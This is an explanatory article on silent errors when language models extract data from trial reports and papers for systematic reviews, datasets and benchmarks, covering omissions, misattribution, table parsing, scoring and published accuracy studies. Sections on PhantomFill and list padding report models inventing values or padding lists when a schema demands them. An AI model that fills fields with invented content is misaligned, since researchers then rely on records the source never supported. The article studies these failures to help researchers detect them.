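# Silent errors when language models extract data for research and evaluation

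## What automated data extraction is and when an error is silent

Data extraction means turning the content of a document, chart or text into values in a fixed set of fields. For example, a medical researcher might copy the number of patients and their average result from a trial report into a spreadsheet, or a political scientist might read a thousand speeches and mark each one as for or against a tax. People used to do nearly all of this by hand, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of it.

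In automated data extraction, a researcher gives a language model a document and a schema, which lists each field and the type of value it takes. The model returns the completed fields, usually as JSON, a plain-text format that other software can read. The values then go into a table for analysis.

Suppose a trial report (an invented one) contains this passage:

> We assigned 120 adults with knee pain to an exercise programme or to usual care. At 12 weeks, mean pain on a 0–100 scale was 34.2 (SD 18.5) in the 57 exercise participants who remained and 41.6 (SD 19.3) in the 55 usual-care participants. At 24 weeks the means were 38.0 and 42.3.

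Someone who wants to know how exercise affects knee pain after 12 weeks needs one row from it:

| Outcome | Week | Exercise: number | Exercise: mean | Exercise: SD | Usual care: number | Usual care: mean | Usual care: SD | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, 0–100 | 12 | 57 | 34.2 | 18.5 | 55 | 41.6 | 19.3 | not reported |

The row is a record, here one comparison in one trial, and each cell is a field. SD stands for standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores spread around the mean. The last field correctly holds "not reported" because the report gives no ages. Anyone can calculate from the record that pain was 7.4 points lower with exercise, without going back to the report.

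Extraction often takes more than copying. Reports often leave out the standard deviation, according to *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, which sets much of the standard for medical reviews. The extractor then has to calculate it from another statistic, such as the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. If the report had given a standard error of 2.45 for the 57 exercisers, the extractor would have had to multiply 2.45 by √57 to get 18.5.

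### Where the extracted values go

A systematic review collects the studies that bear on one clearly stated question and combines their findings using explicit methods, set in advance as far as possible. Many of these reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of the separate studies into one summary number. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, the standard guideline for reporting reviews, lists what a meta-analysis needs from each study as an estimate of the effect and its variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For the knee trial, both are calculated from the six numbers in the middle of the row, so an error in any of those numbers can change the summary number.

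A labelled dataset is a collection of texts, images or other items, each with a category or score attached. Researchers count the labels or use them in a regression. Each extracted label is a judgement about a whole item, such as "this speech opposes the tax", so there may be no single phrase in the text to check it against.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for measuring what AI models can do. In an automated benchmark, software grades the responses, and that software is often itself a language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists comparing models and assessing whether a model could help with cyberattacks among the reasons for running such tests. Many benchmarks need an answer key, and when the questions are about documents, a person or a program has to extract the answers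 first. If an answer in the key is wrong, the software marks a correct response as an error.

### Omitted, fabricated and misattributed values

The model can make three kinds of error in the knee-pain row. Leaving the usual-care SD blank would be an omission, because the report gives it as 19.3. A mean age of 61 would be a fabricated value, because it appears nowhere in the report. An exercise mean of 38.0 at 12 weeks would be a misattributed value, because the report gives that number for week 24.

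A "fabricated" value is one that the source does not contain, whatever the cause. Even a dropped digit can produce one. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes a case in which people had recorded a standard deviation of 11.1 years as 1.1, and a comparison with a model's extraction revealed the error.

People also misattribute values. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions*, an assessment of 24 published reviews, found a meta-analysis whose authors had swapped the hospital admissions of the treatment and control groups in one trial. Correcting the swap changed the pooled risk ratio from 0.73 to 0.78.

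Research on human extraction often uses two classes of error. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, for example, divides errors into omitted information and incorrect information. With language models, it helps to divide the incorrect values further, because a simple search of the document finds some of them and not others. A search for a mean age of 61 finds nothing, but a search for 38.0 succeeds, so the misattributed value looks confirmed. Misattribution may also be the more common error, at least in some material. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which extracts descriptions of machine-learning datasets from papers, found that models often put valid information in the wrong field.

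### Scoring an extraction

To score an extraction one needs a reference standard, meaning a set of answers, usually made by people, that counts as correct. Take a made-up set of 100 fields. The source documents report a value for 90 of them and nothing for the other 10, and a model fills them in like this:

| | Source reports a value (90 fields) | Source reports none (10 fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Model enters the correct value | 72 | – |
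| Model enters a wrong value | 1 | 1 |
| Model leaves the field blank | 17 | 9 |

Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct. The model entered 74 values, 72 of them correct, so precision is 72/74, or 97%. Recall is the share of reported values that the model extracted correctly, which is 72/90, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all fields that are correct, including those correctly left blank. With 72 correct values and 9 correct blanks in 100 fields, accuracy is 81%.

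A researcher who checks the finished table by picking filled cells and looking them up in the documents is measuring precision. She will find about one wrong entry in 37 and may well conclude that the extraction is excellent, even though 17 values that should be in the table are missing. Real results can also combine high precision with lower recall. Gartlehner's preliminary figures for extraction by a model with a human check were 99.4% precision and 86.4% recall.

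Concordance is how often two extractions agree, whether or not both are right. Suppose a person fills in the same 100 fields and matches the model on 70 of its correct values, on all 9 correct blanks, and on 6 of its 17 omissions. Concordance is 85%, but six of those agreements are shared mistakes. Rereading every field takes a lot of work, so reviewers may reread only the fields where two extractions differ. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a study on 100 trials, adopts that plan. In the made-up set, treating every agreement as correct would put the model's accuracy at 87% when it is 81%. The protocol also counts a wrongly extracted value as a false negative, like an omission. Counted that way, the precision above would rise from 97% to 99% with no change in the data, which is a reason to check each study's definitions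 before comparing its percentages with another's.

Low concordance does not necessarily mean that someone made an error. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, a second team repeated published reviews, and 19 of 46 extracted estimates differed for reasons other than software. The team attributed only three of these differences to reviewer error. More often, the original reviewers and the second team had read a plot slightly differently, or the review had not specified which of several results to extract.

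### When an error is silent

A silent error is a wrong or missing value that passes whatever checks the researchers run and enters the analysis unnoticed. The same mistake may be silent in one project and caught in another, depending on the checks each uses.

The most common check in automated pipelines is on format. If the model returns broken JSON, or the words "about 34" where the schema requires a number, the software rejects the output. The pipeline behind *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), a database of solar-cell results, sends rejected output back to the model with the error message, up to three times. But if the model returns 38.0 instead of 34.2, the software accepts it, because 38.0 is a number between 0 and 100 and is in the right field.

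*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and scored the format and content of their answers separately. On text, GPT-5.4 returned output that fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but fewer than half of its records fully matched the reference answer. The size of this gap is not a good guide to current error rates, because the scoring was harsh ("United States" for "American" counts as wrong), the models ran with reasoning off or reduced, and newer models have since come out. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole gap to these factors. In one of the paper's examples, people in a meeting describe a product's target market as aged 15 to 35, and a model records 25 to 35, an error that a reader can detect only by checking the transcript.

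Omissions pose a different problem because a blank is often the correct entry. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which describes a dataset on cold spray (a method of coating surfaces with metal powder), reports that fields were missing from some outputs, either because the article had not reported the value or because the model had missed it. Making a field compulsory means a missing value raises an error, but that works only if every article reports the value. Otherwise the schema has to accept "not reported", and a model that overlooks a value can enter that instead.

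Checks on content catch more errors. Cochrane requires reviewers to compare the size and direction of each effect in the review with the original report. If a model swapped the two groups in the knee trial, exercise would appear to make pain worse, and anyone who had read the report's conclusion would notice. If the model instead put the week-24 mean in the exercise field, the benefit would shrink from 7.4 points to 3.6 but keep its direction, so a reviewer who checked only direction would miss the error. Errors are even less likely to be caught after publication. Li and colleagues observe that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors.

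### From fields to records

Studies usually report errors per field, but an analysis uses whole records. One wrong standard deviation is enough to distort the knee trial's contribution to a meta-analysis, even if every other field is correct.

If each field is wrong with probability *e*, and errors strike independently, then a record with *m* fields contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*. At 2% per field and 20 fields this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. An extraction that is "98% accurate" thus has something wrong in every third row. (The something may be trivial, such as a misspelt author's name. It is worth asking which fields the errors fall in.)

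Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper that presents a commercial memory system for AI agents, gives the general form. A language model writes the fields one after another, each in the light of those it has already written, so the probability that the whole record is right is a product

P(record correct) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ,

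where *q*ᵢ is the probability that field *i* is right given that all the earlier ones are. If the model picks the wrong outcome in the first field, the time point and the mean are likely to be wrong with it.

Such clustering lowers the number of records that contain an error for a given error rate. With 2% of fields wrong and 20 fields to a record, the share of records containing an error can range from 2%, if every field in the affected records is wrong, to 40%, if no record has more than one error. The 33% for independent errors is near the top of that range.

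Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report recent figures for whole documents in *ExtractBench Pro*. They work for a company that sells extraction software, and they built their 100 synthetic documents to be hard, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary paperwork. GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent that can reopen the file and write programs to process it, scored 96.3% on fields (a measure that combines precision and recall) and got 59 of the 100 documents entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on fields, at 93.1%, but got 61 documents entirely right, so the ranking depends on whether one counts fields or whole documents.

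Errors in the same data are strongly clustered. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.2% on a group of 22 documents that average about 5,500 values each. If errors were independent at that rate, a document of average length would have practically no chance of being extracted without errors, yet six of the 22 were. Zhang and colleagues show how a single misreading can cause many errors. In a report of investment holdings, overlooking a note that a later filing replaces the earlier tables makes 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. Each wrong value appears in the document, but in a table that no longer applies.

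### How people do it

Cochrane's rules for systematic reviews require at least two people to extract outcome data from every report independently, using a form the team has already tested. They then compare entries. Most disagreements are due to one person's mistake, and the extractors resolve these by discussion. For the rest, a third person can arbitrate or the team can contact the trial's authors. Cochrane recommends double extraction for descriptive details, such as the setting or the participants' ages, but does not require it.

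Many teams save time by having one person extract the data and another verify the entries against the report. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only one study comparing this method with independent extraction by two people. In that study, which covered 30 trials, independent extraction produced fewer errors but took 49 minutes longer on average. They judged the evidence behind the established standards to be weak, and the human error rates they collected were high enough that a model could make some errors and still match human extractors.

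Independent extraction exposes errors when two readers make mistakes in different places, because their entries then disagree. It doesn't catch a value that both overlook. A verifier is even less likely to catch errors, since the entry is already filled in and it is easiest to agree with it.

Language models can take over different parts of this arrangement. In the protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaces the first reader and a person still verifies its entries. In a smaller part of the study, the model also replaces the verifier and checks its own extractions against the trial report.

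## How models go wrong when reading text and tables

A person extracting data from a trial report looks at the printed page, but a language model often gets a text version made by another program. The model then has to find the right passage, match each number to its group, outcome and time point, convert units where necessary and fill in the fields. Each step can go wrong, and the error often produces a value that looks normal.

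### From PDF to text

Most papers circulate as PDFs. *Ontology-aligned structuring and reuse of multimodal materials data and workflows* (2026) explains that a PDF stores each character and its position on the page, but not which characters form a word, a paragraph or a table. A program called a parser has to work this out from the layout. In a two-column article, it may read straight across both columns and join unrelated lines. It may also misplace captions or break tables apart.

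Anyone who opens the converted text will notice spliced sentences, but in a project with thousands of papers, perhaps nobody will open it. Smaller faults are easier to miss. *Tabular PDF Information Extraction with Local LLMs and Layout-Aware Parsing* (2026) mentions ligatures, single characters that stand for two or more letters, such as the "fi" in "fibrosis". If the parser doesn't convert a ligature into separate letters, a simple search for "fibrosis" can miss the passage.

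Some PDF parsers read the characters stored in the file, while others reconstruct the text from an image of the page. Parsers that work from images may introduce transcription errors or invented text, according to *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026). If such a parser turns 34.2 into 84.2, the model will report the wrong value even if it copies the text correctly. The error can be found only by checking the value against the PDF, because the converted text also contains 84.2.

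An early test gives some idea of how much conversion can matter. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024), GPT-4 needed a third-party plug-in to read PDFs and got 68.8% of the requested items right across ten articles. Most of the errors came from the plug-in. When the researchers supplied selected passages instead, GPT-4 got everything right. (Selecting the passages also spared the model the search, so conversion may not explain the whole gain.)

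### Losing the structure of a table

Suppose the knee trial also printed its mean pain scores in a table, with "Exercise" centred over two columns and "Usual care" over the next two. A parser that ignores the merged header cells might produce this:

```
Exercise  Usual care
Week 12  Week 24  Week 12  Week 24
Pain  34.2  38.0  41.6  42.3
```

All four means are there, but there are only two group names for them. If the model takes the first two numbers as exercise and usual care, it records 38.0 for usual care at week 12, and the apparent benefit of exercise drops from 7.4 points to 3.8. A good model would probably avoid this error here because the week labels are repeated. But real tables can have several layers of headers, and *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) lists merged cells and nested headers among the causes of misaligned or lost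 data.

Benchmark scores don't reliably show whether a parser keeps tables intact. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) compared common rule-based scores for table extraction with 1,554 human ratings and found correlations below 0.70. Scores from a language model judge had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ratings.

### Finding the right passage

Many pipelines give the model only part of the document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the text into chunks and passes on only those that seem relevant to the question. If it picks the wrong chunks, the model may enter "not reported" for something the document does report.

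In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline using Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model, on 24 public-health articles at the UK Health Security Agency. The pipeline returned no study period for seven articles and sometimes gave the manuscript's submission date for others. It also took some outcomes from the introduction or discussion, where authors mention things they didn't measure.

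The reviewers found only two invented entries among 173 fields, compared with 37 major errors of other kinds. The prompt may have contributed to the problems with dates, since it called for the study's duration, "e.g., 10 weeks", while the reviewers expected calendar dates.

### Keeping numbers with what they measure

A results section may contain dozens of similar numbers, each belonging to one pair of variables, one statistical method and perhaps one subgroup. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested whether models keep each number with its variables, method and subgroup. It used 52 papers on five subjects: hotel energy use; body measurements and eyesight; plants under stress; carbon storage and biodiversity; and compassion and burnout. One expert recorded every association the papers report.

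GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL then answered increasingly complex queries. The simplest were for a single property, such as the sample size, and others were for properties that belong together, such as a variable and its unit. The hardest were for complete associations, each with its predictor, outcome, statistical method, any conditions and effect size (here the strength of the association, such as a correlation or an odds ratio). A last group was for statistics across all the papers on a subject, such as their mean sample size.

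In November 2026, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, repeated the test on the same papers with GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models. Both studies report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. An answer counts as correct only if every field in it matches the reference and it names the right paper, so these are scores for whole records. Multiplied by 100, they are:

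| Query | GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, average | GPT-5.4, all papers on a subject at once | GPT-5.4, one paper at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72 | 86 | 93 |
| Sample size | 70 | 87 | 78 |
| Population | 35 | 40 | 33 |
| All variables | 44 | 78 | 78 |
| Variables with units | 25 | 56 | 66 |
| Predictor–outcome pairs | 26 | 41 | 40 |
| Pairs with method | 21 | 44 | 48 |
| Complete associations | 0 | 23 | 45 |

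The scoring and some of the queries changed between the studies, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure progress directly. In both studies, the models did much better at listing variables than at reporting how those variables relate.

Tan and D'Souza name four failures, which they describe in general terms without quoting individual records.

The first error is role reversal, in which a model swaps predictor and outcome. For example, a paper reports that compassion predicts burnout, but the model records that burnout predicts compassion. Exact swaps made up 688 (15.5%) of the 4,430 wrong answers to queries about variable pairs. The models often assigned roles by order of mention, even though the papers contained clues such as table headers reading "predictor" and "outcome". A swap doesn't affect a simple correlation, which is the same in both directions, but it can make a regression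 coefficient meaningless.

In drift between analyses, the model returns the right pair of variables but attaches the method, condition or effect size of another analysis in the same paper. It happens when a paper uses the same variables more than once, for example when it relates a hotel's floor area to its energy use in a simple correlation and again in a regression that includes occupancy. This error accounted for 518 of 2,403 wrong answers (21.6%) to the two most complex queries when the models read one paper at a time.

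Models also merge distinct results. If a paper reports the link between body weight and short sight separately for boys and girls, the model may return one row instead of two. The table then has too few rows, but no blank cell to show that one is missing. Tan and D'Souza infer this merging from recall on complete associations, which averaged 0.45 in papers with one to five of them and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. The decline may be real, but the recall values are doubtful. They are hard to reconcile with the F1 of 0.00 for the same query, because a model with no correct answers also has a recall of zero.

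The paper's abstract and its error analysis give different fourth failures. The abstract lists numbers assigned to the wrong place, such as a correlation for floor area recorded under occupancy. (In materials databases, a value can be assigned to the wrong compound.) The error analysis includes some of these under drift but doesn't count them separately. Its fourth failure is that small errors grow when someone calculates with the results. The mean sample size was wrong in over 60% of cases, because leaving out a single paper changes it.

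Tan and D'Souza conclude that models recognise individual pieces of information but fail to keep them together. Their error counts alone don't establish this, because swaps and drift each account for less than a quarter of the wrong answers they were counted among. The November study adds better evidence. When Tan and colleagues also accepted answers with too much or too little detail, the average score for linked study details, such as a population and its sample size, rose from 21 to 71, so most of those errors were differences in detail. For queries that link variables with units, methods or effect sizes, the score rose only from 36 to 47.

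### Long inputs and dense results

Both studies ran the queries on single papers and on all the papers about a subject joined together. Tan and colleagues report that the joined inputs were 107,000 to 176,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Averaged over the five models in the November study, the score for single facts (country, sample size and population) was higher with joined papers, at 70 against 63. But the score for linked variables, units, methods and effect sizes fell from 48 to 38, and GPT-5.4's score for complete associations halved.

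One likely reason is that a longer input contains more similar details. Ten papers about hotels may each have a floor area, a regression and a coefficient around 0.4, and the model has to match each detail to the right paper. Tan and D'Souza also cite earlier research in which models often ignored or misused information in the middle of a long input.

The answer gets longer as well. Each subject has between 153 and 328 effect sizes, and when papers are joined, the model has to list them all in one response. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the length of the answer matters more than the length of the input. It tested six models from late 2025 on a range of documents, including credit agreements that average 137 pages but need only 13 fields. The four models that could open files of that length got 81% to 87% of the fields right. Research papers averaged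 only 42 pages, but their answers had about 310 list items because of long reference lists, and no model got more than 49% of the fields right.

Many of the failures Ferguson and colleagues saw were easy to detect because the model returned broken JSON or no output. Errors are harder to detect when a model reads a dense results section and returns a valid list that omits some or even all of the results. The smallest model in the November study, Qwen 3.5 9B, returned an empty list for 66 of 390 queries on joined papers, and software may treat those papers as reporting nothing.

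### Do newer models still do this?

GPT-5.4 did far better on complete associations than the models in the February study, although the new scoring may explain part of the gain. When given one paper at a time, it scored 78 for listing the variables but only 40 for pairing them. Its score fell no further when it also had to extract the method, conditions and effect size, so its main difficulty seems to be working out which variables go together and in which role. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, scored 46 on complete associations, about the same as GPT-5.4.

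Several features of the test make the scores uncertain. The first author alone made the reference standard. GPT-5.4 ran only once, and the models worked from parsed text, so any parsing errors could lower their scores. The models also had no tools and could not reopen the paper, so Tan and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound for more elaborate systems.

No published test appears to cover the extraction of complete associations by the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's high field score on ExtractBench Pro, but that benchmark doesn't test the association between variables in research papers. Still, the misread investment report in that benchmark resembles drift, since the values came from tables that no longer applied. Newer models probably make such errors less often, but how much less often in a dense results section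 is unknown.

### Converting units

Attaching units is easier than pairing variables, but it still lowered GPT-5.4's score. When the model read one paper at a time, it scored 78 for listing variables and 66 when it also had to give their units.

When a value has to be converted, a simple search of the source can miss a correct entry and find a wrong one. Suppose a trial reports a mean pain score of 3.4 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the schema calls for a scale of 0 to 100. The correct entry is 34, which a search of the report won't find. A model that doesn't convert the score enters 3.4, which the search does find and which is within the permitted range. A search would also find a standard error of 2.45 that a model had copied into the field for the standard deviation.

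### Filling fields that should be empty

A correct value can still get lost when the model writes its output. *HUGO-CS* describes valid JSON in which the model had renamed some fields. Its pipeline repairs the names by matching each unexpected one to the most similar expected name that is missing. Without this repair, software that looks only for the expected names will drop the value.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that restricts output to what a schema allows. According to the guide to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model won't omit a required field or choose a category that isn't on the list, but there is no guarantee that the content is right. In the guide's example for research papers, all four fields are required and none accepts a null (the JSON value for "nothing here"), so a paper without an abstract still gets an entry for one, at best an empty string.

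If the report on the knee trial doesn't give a mean age, but the schema requires one and accepts only a number, the model has to either break the format or fill in an unsupported number.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this conflict with questions that the input couldn't answer. Some inputs were social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. Asked in prose how people had reacted, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When the output had a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40. When every field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, it invented none.

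Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a test with support tickets whose calls had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. Usman didn't test numeric fields, but they also have no room for a note.

Other models behaved differently. On the social media posts, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to use the required form in 39 of 53 trials, which halts the pipeline but makes the failure visible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a reaction in 90% of trials, whether or not it could choose "insufficient evidence", but invented nothing about the support tickets. Nine smaller open-weight models mostly ignored the "insufficient evidence" option. Researchers need to allow an empty value, but they also need to test whether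 their model uses it on their own material.

Instructions can also cause fabrication. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required values that the model can't find. If the schema has no default and the field takes a fixed list of categories, the model must enter the first one. A reader would notice the "#" that the model must enter for missing text, but not a wrong category. Simmons and colleagues saw a milder case, in which a model prompted for relevant subgroups sometimes inferred some that the study didn't describe.

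The problem also affects lists, because a schema can set a minimum number of entries. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models on documents with fewer items than the minimum. Stating the minimum in the schema, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. In one example, a model had to list at least three requests from an email that contained one. It returned the request, a sentence explaining it, and "Thanks, Alan".

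Most of the padding was real text, and about half of the added entries passed a check that they appeared in the document. Only 0.3% of the real-world schemas in one large collection set a minimum of two or more, so this exact problem may not be common. Sending rejected output back to the model is more common, and the perovskite pipeline does it. When the software returned short lists with the error message, the share of padded lists from Qwen3.5-9B rose from 10% to 69%. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect of the stated minimum on average, but they then missed more of the items that were in the document.

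## How accurate extraction for systematic reviews is

Reviewers can't use benchmarks built from hard cases to estimate how many errors to expect in ordinary work. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, counted errors in six systematic reviews still in progress. People extracted data from 63 studies in the usual way. In parallel, Claude extracted the same data and a person verified its entries. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced each answer then compared the two sets, which covered 9,341 data elements (single pieces of information, such as a mean or a sample size).

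| | Claude and a human verifier | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |

Missed items were the most common error with both methods. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team found it hard to track working time consistently.

The result slightly favours Claude. The 95% confidence intervals for major errors overlap (2.2% to 2.8% against 2.4% to 3.1%), so there is no clear difference in the errors that matter most. The intervals for all errors don't overlap, but they are about as narrow as they would be if the 9,341 elements were independent. Each study contributed about 148 elements, and errors in the same study tend to cluster, so the true uncertainty is larger.

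Neither method was close to error-free. At 148 elements per study, a 2.5% error rate means an average of between three and four major errors per study, even after a person had checked the entries. People working without Claude made about four.

The two methods gave the same answer for 77.2% of the elements. Errors can't explain all of the remaining 22.8%, because the two error rates add up to only 20%. For at least 2.8% of the elements, or about 260, the answers must have differed even though both counted as correct.

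None of these figures measures Claude alone. The 91% accuracy for the pair could mean that the verifiers thoroughly corrected a mediocre extraction, or that they approved a good one after a quick look. The models were also early ones (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). With a newer model, verifiers might have less to correct, but they might also check less.

### Models working alone

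Scores are lower without a verifier. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) built a system that fills in the whole table without human involvement during extraction. They developed it on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia and tested it on five newer trials. GPT-4o got 61.6% of the fields right, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, got 75.3%. o3 did better on text fields, such as country or study design (81.7%), than on numbers (74.2%).

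Most of o3's errors were wrong values rather than omissions. Of the fields that needed a value, o3 filled 74.9% correctly and nearly 19% incorrectly, and left 6.5% empty. It also filled 23% of the fields that should have been empty. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, omissions were the main problem. Human verification may explain part of this difference, since a verifier who compares each entry with the report will find wrong values more easily than missing ones.

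In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) repeated a finished review of the economic burden of metastatic pancreatic cancer. They used the extraction feature of Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform, and compared its output with the table people had made for the original review. On average, 73% of the entries for a study were correct, 13% incorrect, 8% missing and 5% incomplete. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 88% across studies.

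Costs had the highest share of incorrect values, averaging 25% and reaching 56% in the worst study. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no hallucinated data, so the incorrect values were probably misread or misattributed. Many of these values would turn up in a search of the article.

### Five systems on the same trials

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five automated systems in *MetaRigor*. Their own system, also called MetaRigor, is built for meta-analysis, as are Manalyzer and meta-pipe. Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI are general-purpose agents that can run code.

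The extraction test used the studies in ten published reviews. Each system received 405 pairs, each made up of a study and a target. The target specifies the comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. The reference standard contains 195 reported results. For an outcome such as death, a complete result has four numbers: the deaths and the patients in each group. For an outcome such as a pain score, it has six, like the core of the knee trial's record. A result counts as wrong if any of its numbers is wrong.

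All five systems first used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Xie and colleagues then repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

| System | DeepSeek: complete results delivered | Of these, correct | GPT-6.1 Terra: complete results delivered | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 199 | 170 | 144 | 134 |
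| Codex CLI | 195 | 165 | 126 | 120 |
| OpenHands CLI | 179 | 140 | 123 | 115 |
| meta-pipe | 103 | 79 | 58 | 57 |
| Manalyzer | 64 | 63 | 61 | 58 |

With DeepSeek, Manalyzer had a precision of 98% and a recall of 32%. Anyone who checked all 64 of its results against the trial reports would find one error, but 132 of the 195 reported results would still be missing. A gap that large is easier to overlook here than in a small review, because more than half of the table's 405 pairs have no reported result and blanks are normal.

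All five systems produced fewer correct results with GPT-6.1 Terra than with DeepSeek. MetaRigor's wrong results fell from 29 to 10, but its correct results also fell, from 170 to 134. Xie and colleagues don't explain the drop. They instructed the systems to mark a result as unresolved when the evidence was insufficient, and GPT-6.1 Terra may have done this more often. A general lack of ability seems an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6.1 Terra was better at judging risk of bias, which is how far flaws in a trial may have distorted its result. MetaRigor's overall rating matched the reference for 27 of 32 results with GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 20 with DeepSeek.

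Xie and colleagues also removed parts of MetaRigor to see what each contributes. One part, the "task contract", specifies what the model has to decide, which facts it may use and what it must return. Without it, the system running on DeepSeek delivered 8 fewer correct results and 11 more wrong ones. For risk of bias, removing the ordinary code that applies fixed rules to the model's answers had the larger effect. When the model had to apply those rules itself, matching overall ratings fell from 20 to 6.

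Another part of MetaRigor discards a result if any of its numbers lacks a valid link to a place in the source. This removed ten complete results, six wrong and four right. The other 29 wrong results passed, because a valid link shows only that the cited place exists, not that the text there supports the number.

MetaRigor got 88.9% of the individual numbers and 87.2% of the complete results right. If errors in individual numbers were independent, only about 61% of the complete results would be right. The system evidently tends either to get a result entirely right or to miss it entirely.

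These scores call for some caution because Xie and colleagues designed both the test and the system that did best on it. The system's lead in extraction is also small with DeepSeek, where it found only five more correct results than Codex CLI.

### Why the figures differ so much

Accuracy depends partly on the type of data. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 36 trials for the Japanese sepsis guidelines. Depending on the model, 82% to 92% of entries for background details, such as study design and participants, had no errors, compared with 28% to 81% of entries for outcomes, such as deaths.

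But the two kinds of data faced different standards. A background entry counted as free of errors if about 80% of the information was right, while an outcome entry had to have the right numbers. Kataoka and colleagues likewise accepted words with the same meaning but required an exact match for numbers. Numbers may well be harder to extract, but both studies also marked them more strictly, and their scores don't show how much of the gap is due to that. (The strictness is reasonable, since a meta-analysis has no use for a number that is 80% right.)

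The health-economics review only partly fits the pattern. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found the lowest accuracy, 63%, for study characteristics, and the highest, 84%, for patients' use of health care. Costs had more incorrect values than any other category, but slightly higher overall accuracy than study characteristics.

The scoring rule can change the verdict on a tool completely. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested Elicit, a commercial research assistant, on seven items from each of 20 trials. Of the 140 entries, only 6 (4.3%) deviated from what people had extracted. Another 64 (45.7%) were partly the same but lacked important information. One could therefore say that Elicit was wrong in 4% of cases or that it fell short in half of them. For the effects of the intervention, 19 of the 20 entries were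 incomplete. Readers may find an incomplete description useful, but an effect without its standard deviation or group sizes can't go into a meta-analysis as it stands. (The test dates from August and September 2024, when Elicit couldn't read figures, so it says little about the current product.)

Partial credit raises scores. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to extract 21 fields from 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations. If a paper used three methods to evaluate its simulation and the language model listed two, the entry scored 0.67. It would have scored zero under the all-or-nothing rule that Xie and colleagues applied to results.

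Average accuracy was 78% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5, but accuracy on individual fields ranged from 32% to 100%. The 32% was for classifying the authors' academic disciplines in detail, and the 100% was for determining whether the authors state a purpose for their simulation. According to the reference standard, all 536 papers state one, so a program that always answered "yes" would also have scored 100%.

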